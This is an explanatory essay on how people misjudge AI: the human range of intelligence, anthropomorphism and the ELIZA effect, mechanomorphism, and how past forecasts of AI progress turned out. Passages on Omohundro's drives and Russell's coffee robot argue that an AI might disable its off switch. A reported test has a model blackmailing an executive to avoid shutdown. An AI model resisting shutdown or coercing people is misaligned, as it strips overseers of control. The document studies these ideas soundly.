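| Chess | Beginner | Above the best human | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner | Above the best human | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner | Above the best human | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease from images | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 |
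| Labelling photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

Some of these figures are rough. AI Impacts couldn't find the original source for the 1957 chess rating, and the dates for early Go programs rely on informed guesses. The figure for eye disease, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, covers only the top of the range, so crossing all of it might have taken longer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) bases its untrained level on five volunteers, who got between 74% and 89% of the photographs right, and its trained level on the score of one person who had practised. Even large errors wouldn't account for the difference between 49 years and a day.

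Most of the slow cases are games, however, and the time each crossing took also depended on how many people were working on the task and how fast their computers were. AI has progressed much faster in mathematics. In 2020 GPT-3 got fewer than a third of two-digit multiplications right, and six years later AI agents proved the Navier–Stokes result. These were different systems, and the later one was far larger and had tools that GPT-3 lacked, but the advance still took less time than most of the crossings in the table.

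In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that this took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. Five years is much longer than a day, but it still gives governments and schools little time to adapt.

The argument from similar brains has a weakness too. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, even if the machine was hard to design and would be hard to improve. Similarly, harmful mutations can make one person less capable than another, so two people can differ greatly in ability although their brains have almost the same design. People's bodies are also nearly identical in design, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

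A commenter on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?* thinks such figures support Yudkowsky. The commenter says that for abilities with a natural unit, the best people are often only two or three times as good as the worst, a very small difference compared with the gap between a virus and a hypothetical superintelligence.

The size of a gap also depends on how one measures it. Alexander's essay uses the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score about 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is bigger than the step from chimpanzee to human as a ratio (5 times against 3), but smaller as a difference (2 points against 5). Nobody knows which measure, if either, reflects the effort of building a better AI. The similarity of human brains therefore helps little in predicting how fast machines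 will cross the human range. Records of how long they took to cross it on particular tasks are a better guide, although these times vary from 3 years to 49.

### Moravec's paradox

People also tend to assume that whatever is hard for them will be hard for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that the senses and movement had improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract thought had had very little time to evolve. We are therefore much better at seeing than at algebra, which is why seeing feels easier.

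Alexander's essay compares the human brain to a powerful computer owned by a girl whose parents let her run only the game Minecraft on it. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game. It can manage only a few operations a second, although the computer running it does billions. The brain similarly does enormous amounts of processing when a person catches a ball, but most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. A cheap pocket calculator does better because it is built for arithmetic.

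Moravec's paradox isn't a reliable rule. Recognising what is in a photograph is easy for people, yet programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years. The paradox is memorable because it picks out the surprising cases. Adding two and two is easy for both people and machines, and proving the Riemann hypothesis was long beyond both, but nobody finds those cases paradoxical. The paradox is therefore a reason to doubt forecasts based on human difficulty, but not a reason to expect machines to master the tasks easiest for people last.

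### Guessing one ability from another

People rarely have a formal test to go on, so they ask a language model a few questions and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses in an online survey. Participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses about questions from 79 sets of tests, covering subjects from mathematics and law to logic puzzles.

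For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. To find out when they would, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the responses. BERT could distinguish a pair that had changed people's minds from one that hadn't about 81% of the time. It predicted that a wrong answer would change an estimate 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time. If a model got a simple question about colours wrong, people would probably doubt that it could do complex chemistry, but a right answer about colours would make little difference.

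That is a sensible way to judge a student, because someone who doesn't know their colours is unlikely to know chemistry, but it works less well for machines. When Llama-2, a language model from Meta, correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending, people became more confident that it could work out a sum with small whole numbers, but it got that wrong. It also correctly identified what David Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify the clearly immoral act when one person stabbed someone and another took away his son's games for skipping school.

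A more capable model can therefore be less useful in practice. Suppose one program can do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. Anyone who sees the second program solve an advanced problem will probably trust it with basic calculus too, and will get wrong answers. Users of the first program would avoid this mistake because they would ask it only for arithmetic.

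To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues had to score people's confidence. Let b be someone's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a model will answer correctly. The score is

b if the model is right, and α(1 − b) if it is wrong

where α sets how much mistakes matter. They then scaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, GPT-4 did best of eight models, with 0.569 against 0.466 for the much weaker Alpaca. With α = 99, which suits someone who will rely on a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 did worst, with 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392.

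Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can create false confidence. But the second gap is tiny, and it depends on BERT's predictions of what people would think. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, and both models' scores imply that people would have given those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. The safer conclusion is that people would have trusted GPT-4's mistakes about as much as Alpaca's. Language models have improved a lot since then, and people who use them every day may have become better at guessing what they can do.

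### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI will probably remain uneven, combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. The Go program KataGo, which could beat any professional but lost to the ring trick, fits their description.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think critics make too much of image-recognition programs' mistakes. Researchers can make a program label a picture as something entirely different by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Some critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which people don't usually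 treat as evidence that humans lack intelligence. The comparison has limits, because the errors can still have practical consequences, such as a car mistaking an altered stop sign for something else.

People can also make too much of a model's success. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. These tests are useful mainly because people who score high tend to have other abilities too. But that connection comes from studying humans, and a machine can do well at the puzzles without having the other abilities. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) similarly criticise the use of standardised and multiple-choice exams to measure models. They recommend adding tests that reflect how people use models and the particular ways models go wrong.

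Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence can be put on a single scale. Any overall score depends on the weight given to each task, and they see no neutral way to choose the weights. If they are right, AI can't reach "the human level" on a particular date, and Yudkowsky's line from mouse to Einstein and beyond doesn't measure anything.

This may be too strong. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared hundreds of language models and found that models that did better on one kind of test generally did better on the others. A single scale may therefore be fairly good for comparing language models with each other, even if it is poor for comparing them with people. The choice of weights also matters less as machines fall behind humans at fewer tasks, and a machine that beat the best humans at nearly every task would come out ahead on almost any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel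 think such a machine is much less likely than one with some lasting weaknesses. But a weakness matters only if it affects the machine's task and nothing else can make up for it. GPT-4, for example, was poor at counting but could make up for this by running code.

People who judge AI by what humans find difficult can overestimate or underestimate how much of their own job it can do. Most jobs mix tasks that people find hard with tasks they hardly notice. A lawyer who sees an AI pass the bar exam may expect to be replaced soon, although the exam doesn't test whether an AI can calm an angry client or notice that a witness is hiding something. Another lawyer who sees the same AI make a silly mistake about a date may decide that it is useless and miss that it can already do much of the research.

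## Attributing human motives, or none, to machines

A lawyer who expects too much of an AI's research will discover the mistake when a citation turns out to be wrong. Mistakes about what a machine wants or feels are harder to notice, and people have made them even with very simple programs.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote one of the first programs that could hold a typed conversation. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program searched each sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence to a template and rearranged the pieces. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", such a program could pick out "you" and "me", keep the words between them, and reply "What makes you think I hate you". It would have handled any other verb the same way.

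Weizenbaum made ELIZA answer like a psychotherapist because patients accept a therapist who seems to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user complains early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types "Bullies", and ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. ELIZA had found no keyword in "Bullies" and reused something she had typed earlier, though the reply reads like a therapist's insight. Weizenbaum wrote that the insight people saw in such replies was "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

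Joseph Weizenbaum expected his chatbot ELIZA to stop impressing people once they knew how it worked. But in a 1976 book he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. This has become the standard story about how easily people are fooled, although she may just not have wanted her boss to read what she was typing.

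*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines the *ELIZA effect* as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. It also cites the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who point out that the impression soon wears off with ELIZA but not with modern language models. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes the best-known recent case, in which the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and tried to get it a lawyer. Few if any experts agreed that LaMDA was conscious.

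### When people see a mind in a machine

People are more likely to curse at a computer than at a stapler. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why people treat some things as human more than others. People know much more about human minds than about any other kind, so they rely on that knowledge when something resembles a person. They also treat things as human when they badly want to understand or predict what those things will do, and when they lack company.

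Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested the second factor in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010). Among 49 students, those whose computers often went wrong were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). To find out whether unpredictability was the cause, the researchers described 30 gadgets to another 32 people. One was Clocky, a furry alarm clock that could run away or jump on its owner when they pressed snooze. Some participants read that the owner could program which it would do, and others read that the owner had no control over this. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how much the gadgets had minds and feelings, the unpredictable versions averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so hardly anyone thought the gadgets really had intentions.

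A chatbot can trigger all three factors because it talks, its answers are hard to predict, and it is available at any hour. The talking may matter most. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes an experiment in which one-year-olds watched a person talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped in reply. Babies seem to treat even an object like this as an agent if it takes turns in a conversation.

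The theory explains when people attribute a mind to something, not whether they are right to do so. Lonely people credit their pets with more humanlike minds than other people do, but that doesn't mean pets have no thoughts. The theory also implies that people would be especially tempted to attribute a humanlike mind to a superintelligence, because they would badly want to predict its behavior but couldn't. The students in Barrett and Keil's study, who attributed human limits to an all-seeing supercomputer, may be an early example.

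Experts also describe machines in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng used a small language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of words such as "model" or "system" in the abstracts of computer science papers. Between January 2023 and December 2024, the share of abstracts about large language models with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from just over 40% to 48%. This measures how researchers write, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who writes that a model "hallucinates" may just want a short word for producing false statements. Ibrahim and Cheng also accept that human comparisons have been useful. For example, telling models to think step by step, as a teacher might tell a pupil, made them better at hard problems.

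### What people believe about current chatbots

In mid-2024, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 2025). 57% chose a number above 1, but half of all participants answered 6 or lower. Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for abilities such as planning and memory, but only 12 for feelings such as fear and happiness.

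The wording of the question makes a large difference. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, found that only one in five American adults in 2023 thought some AI was already sentient. People seem to attribute consciousness readily when a survey lets them answer "some". *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which most participants attributed at least a little consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner. In a survey of AI researchers that Freire and colleagues cite, the median researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, and a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034. A rating of 6 out of 100 isn't quite the same as a 6% chance, but on this evidence typical members of the public weren't very far from the researchers.

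Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether these beliefs affected behaviour. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer supposedly from ChatGPT, and could then change theirs. Those who considered ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feelings took it slightly less often. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative Sample* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found substantial differences between people on Prolific and a nationally representative group, so the exact percentages may not hold for Americans in general.

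People who turn to chatbots for company are more likely to believe that AI understands and cares about them. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI for emotional or social purposes in May 2026. Of these, 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person, and 36% that it cares about their well-being. As the third factor in Epley's theory would predict, people with little social connection were more likely to feel understood than people with a lot (55% against 34%). The gap between heavy and light users of AI was much larger (61% against 14%). Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more, which may then persuade them that AI understands them, or people who already feel understood may come back more often. One poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

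Such answers are also ambiguous. "AI understands me" could mean that the AI has a mind, or only that its replies are usually relevant. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically studied what people believe when they say a chatbot is conscious.

### The cold, literal machine

People can also assume that a machine must be cold, literal and predictable just because it is a machine. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call this *mechanomorphism* in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Freire and colleagues instead use the word for treating people and other non-machines like machines.

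Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Kasparov, who was asked in 1989 whether a computer would ever be world chess champion. He called the idea ridiculous, said that "a machine will always remain a machine", and asked the interviewer to imagine one writing poetry. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that he expected a computer to play like a person without intuition or imagination, and so to miss the moves that a person would need those faculties to find. Deep Blue had neither, but it found such moves by calculating. They compare his expectation to thinking that a robot arm will go limp because it has no blood. On their account, mechanomorphism rests on the same assumption as anthropomorphism, that a mind can work only in the human way. People who assume this conclude either that a working machine must be humanlike or that a machine that isn't humanlike can't work.

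Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, but they reject some popular arguments for that conclusion. One is that AIs will take revenge because people made them work without pay, which assumes that AIs would feel resentment as humans do. Another is that an AI will carry out some task until it destroys humanity, without realising that nobody wanted this. They think a machine clever enough to do so much damage would very likely know what people had meant, and that the danger is that it wouldn't care.

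*The Matrix* (1999) combines the two mistakes. Its machines regard human illogic and emotion with disgust. A viewer who expects this must assume both that machines are purely logical and that they feel a strong emotion about people who aren't.

Mechanomorphism was a more reasonable mistake in 1989 than it is now. Almost every program people had used by then did exactly what its instructions said, even when the instructions were wrong. Language models often work out what someone meant from a vague or misspelled request, so experience with those older programs is no longer a good guide.

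### Whether fear of ambitious machines is projection

Critics of the idea that AI might seize power often say that it comes from anthropomorphism. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and that being clever doesn't make anyone want to rule the world. In Scientific American in 2019, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans evolved instincts to survive and dominate others, but that AI has no such history and so need not have those instincts.

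This argument depends on two premises. The first is that human ambition comes from evolution rather than intelligence, which is plausible, since many brilliant people have little interest in power. The second is that nothing in how people build and use machines will give the machines a substitute for ambition.

Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom deny the second premise. They agree with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, and Bostrom has defended that claim at length. But Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine built only to play chess would resist being switched off and try to acquire more computers, unless its designers took special care to prevent this. It can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it win. Almost any other goal would give it similar reasons.

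The AI researcher Stuart Russell put a version of this to LeCun in an online debate in 2019, using a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 99% to 100%. If doing so has no downside, a robot with only that goal will do it, without any fear of death or wish for power.

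LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal with no safeguards. In the example, an easy safeguard is to penalize the robot for touching the switch. If the penalty is more than 1% of the value of the coffee, the robot will leave the switch alone. But it might then lock the door so that nobody could reach the switch, unless the designers had thought of that too. LeCun's argument therefore depends on designers foreseeing the important loopholes, or at least finding them before the machine can do much harm.

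Omohundro's argument depends on demanding premises. The machine has to plan ahead towards some goal, be able to get resources or prevent a shutdown, and have no other goal that outweighs the benefit of doing so. A program that translates one sentence and stops wouldn't benefit from a second computer. The argument is much stronger for a machine that runs a company for years, but even then it shows only that the machine would have some reason to seek power. Seeking power might not be worth much effort if it improved the machine's results by only 1%.

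Yudkowsky argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that expecting a machine to be kind can also be projection. He has illustrated this with a case from biology. Some biologists in the 1960s thought that animals would have fewer young when food was scarce, for the good of the group, which is the solution a considerate person would choose. In the 1970s Michael Wade kept groups of flour beetles and repeatedly bred from the smallest groups. He got smaller groups, but partly because the beetles ate more of one another's young.

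Pinker's essay has a similar weakness. He wrote that people who predict disaster never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. This works well as a counterexample to the idea that intelligence always brings a desire for conquest, but it gives no reason to expect peaceful machines, because women are also human and share men's evolutionary history.

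Critics can fairly say that stories of resentful robots project human motives onto machines, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on machines having human drives. Critics can still reject his conclusion by showing that real machines don't meet his premises.

### Wariness of upstarts

Human instincts may affect how convincing people find an argument, even one that doesn't rely on human drives. Magnus Vinding's *Two biases relevant to expected AI scenarios* suggests two reasons people might overestimate the chance of a sudden takeover, in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else.

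He takes one from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans lived in egalitarian bands that joined forces against anyone trying to dominate them. Evolution may therefore have made people quick to suspect upstarts. The other comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks Westerners give individuals too much credit for inventions. Most inventions combine many small contributions, and several people often come up with the same invention at about the same time. People with both tendencies might readily believe a story in which a single brilliant machine gains power through its inventions.

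Vinding says this is a reason to be somewhat more sceptical of such scenarios and to recheck the reasoning, not to dismiss them. His argument holds only if people extend their suspicion of human upstarts to machines strongly enough to change their forecasts. That is plausible, but he cites no experiment that tested it. The same instinct could also mislead people in the opposite direction. If people evolved to watch for boasters and bullies, they might fail to notice a polite program that gained influence because everyone found it useful.

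The point about inventors is harder to apply to AI than it looks. The Navier–Stokes proof was the collective work of thousands of agents, but one company ran them all. If a single developer can run a large research community on its own computers, innovation could be as collective as Henrich says and still be concentrated in one company.

### Machines that learned from people

Omohundro and Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 about machines in general, which might have nothing in common with people. Language models learn from text that people wrote and can pick up human habits from it, so attributing human traits to them isn't always a mistake.

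Attributing motives to a machine can also help people predict what it will do. Freire and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program. Someone who assumes that the program "wants" to protect its queen can often guess its next move without believing that it feels anything.

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which describes a test of its AI model Claude Opus 4. Researchers gave the model access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. In 96% of runs, the model threatened to expose him. Someone who assumed the model would act like a ruthless employee might have predicted this. But the result doesn't show why the model did it. It may have worked out that it couldn't finish its job after a shutdown, as Omohundro would expect, or it may have followed the pattern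 of the many stories in which a cornered character resorts to blackmail.

Reasoning errors are easier to compare, because psychologists have recorded in detail how people get certain puzzles wrong. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) gave twelve such tasks to seven models, ten times each. The table shows the results for four of them, as percentages of all answers. The rest were mostly correct answers with faulty reasoning.

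| Model | Correct, with sound reasoning | Wrong in the typical human way | Wrong in some other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude 2 | 55% | 13% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 22% | 44% |
| Llama 2 (smallest version) | 3% | 17% | 61% |

Most of the wrong answers were not the ones people tend to give. One task was the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times in three, but most people think it makes no difference. The smallest Llama 2 model gave the same wrong answer, but its reasoning contained a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make. Its explanation was that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, so the outcome was the same either way.

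These models are now far out of date, and the puzzles are famous enough that the models had probably seen some of them in training. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also cite an experiment by Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues in which smaller models mostly gave strange answers to trick questions. Larger ones gave the tempting wrong answer that people give, and GPT-4 was mostly right. If that pattern is general, humanlike errors on such puzzles may have been a stage that models passed through.

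Researchers can also deliberately train models to reproduce human errors. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' theories did. This shows that a language model can closely imitate human decisions when trained to do so, but not that ordinary chatbots do.

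*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, is more informative about ordinary chatbots. It compared several models with representative samples of Americans. People tend to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting, and the models had this bias more strongly. Unlike the people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice.

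Someone who expected the models to reason like people would have predicted the first bias, but not its strength, and would have missed the second. Even the first may not be simply copied from human writing. Cheung and her colleagues compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused both biases.

In their 2026 review, Freire and colleagues still found too little evidence to say that language models reason as people do.

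## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

People have made dated forecasts about AI since the 1950s, so we can compare them with what happened. The best-known early forecasts overestimated how quickly AI would progress, while most of the recent forecasts of language models' abilities were too low.

### The first generation

In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would become chess champion and a computer would write music that critics admired. He thought machines could already think and learn. He said that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as people do, but he gave no year. His line about machines doing any work a man can do dates from 1960, but people usually quote it from a book he published in 1965.

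I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and in 1970 he moved the date 16 years later, to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Muehlhauser (2016) examined how widely other researchers shared this optimism. He concluded that it peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some of the earliest researchers, but not all, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. The great majority of early papers gave no date for human-level AI. People who expected slow progress may also have had less reason to publish forecasts, so the published ones could make the field look more optimistic than it was.

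Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was one of the more cautious researchers. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. That is a fair description of the neural networks that now do both, although they run on fairly conventional chips. In 1977 John McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years.

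The early failures made researchers wary. Muehlhauser knew of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. He thinks another boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. If so, people who say researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI are giving too much weight to one early period.

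### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) checked whether forecasters do keep predicting that. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

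Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. He used dates unchanged even when the prediction concerned a machine slightly below the human level or far above it. Choosing the years required some judgement, since it isn't obvious what year "during this century" means.

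Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise in AI didn't seem to help people predict when it would arrive. Of the 62 expert predictions they examined, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other amateurs. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had put AI roughly similar numbers of years ahead. The experts also disagreed widely, often by 50 years or more.

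Researchers found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The experts' poor predictions didn't surprise Armstrong and Sotala. People get better at a judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades to find out. It is also much harder to predict when someone will have a new idea than when steady work will produce a result. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem.

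However, the sample has a serious weakness. Muehlhauser examined a later version of the collection and found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collectors had links to the futurists, so they may have gathered the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. A search among machine-learning researchers might have produced a different pattern.

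The cluster also doesn't prove that all the forecasts were wrong. A forecast of "twenty years" made in 1960 and the same forecast made in 2010 can't both be right, but the later one still could be. A 2012 forecast that put AI 16 to 25 years ahead points to a date between 2028 and 2037.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveys avoid part of this problem because the organisers choose whom to ask. The table shows when AI researchers and other experts expected the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%. Definitions of human-level AI differed slightly between surveys.

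| Survey | People surveyed | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | 2061 |
| 2019 | AI researchers contacted for the first time | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 |

The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although AI improved a great deal in those years. In the 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers who had also taken part in 2016 moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076.

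Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the date by which researchers expected machines to beat people at everything came forward by 13 years. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks in both years. Those dates came forward by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. It is hard to see why the overall forecast would change so much more than the forecasts for particular tasks.

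The answers also depended on how Grace and colleagues phrased the question. They asked half the researchers how likely human-level AI was within certain numbers of years, and the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys, so 2047 is not a very reliable forecast, and neither is any other single year.

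Researchers were far too cautious about mathematics. In a 2023 survey, they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top journals, and to solve a Millennium-type problem in about 2050. In the next survey, presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the date for a Millennium-type problem was 2054. That forecast had therefore moved slightly later less than two years before the Navier–Stokes proof, unless the two figures differ only because the answers were summarised differently. According to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026.

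### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a long tournament in 2022 on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They tried to persuade each other before giving their final forecasts, whereas people answering a survey spend a few minutes on each question. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, the first whose answers became known.

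Four of them concerned AI's results on tests. The table shows how likely the two groups had thought the results that actually occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
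| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gives something a 10% chance isn't necessarily wrong when it happens, because such things should happen one time in ten. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of error. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But a general improvement in language models made all four more likely, so the participants probably made one large mistake rather than four separate ones.

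The participants overestimated progress in some technologies. In 2024 a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. The AI experts may have done better because they understood AI better, or only because they had a specialist's usual enthusiasm for the subject.

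Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules. One was to assume that nothing would change, and the other was to extrapolate measured trends without further judgement. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than trend extrapolation.

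### Todd's review

Benjamin Todd's review covers a shorter and more recent period. In August 2025 he joined the institute's expert panel and made some forecasts that he says were rushed. The table compares several forecasts from his review with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
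| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, but he did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites other experts who expected slower progress, giving even odds that scores would reach 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

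Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. He also checked *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers considered wildly aggressive. He found that events had moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

Company leaders also expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd reckons that when they promised something in six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have served people well. They were almost the only group to err in this direction, perhaps because they profit when people expect a lot of AI. Their forecasts may have been so close because they had seen systems that outsiders hadn't.

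Todd chose which forecasts to review, and most of those with large errors are about mathematics and programming, where computers can check an AI's answers and progress has been especially fast. His review is therefore good evidence that people underestimated AI in those fields, but weaker evidence about AI in general.

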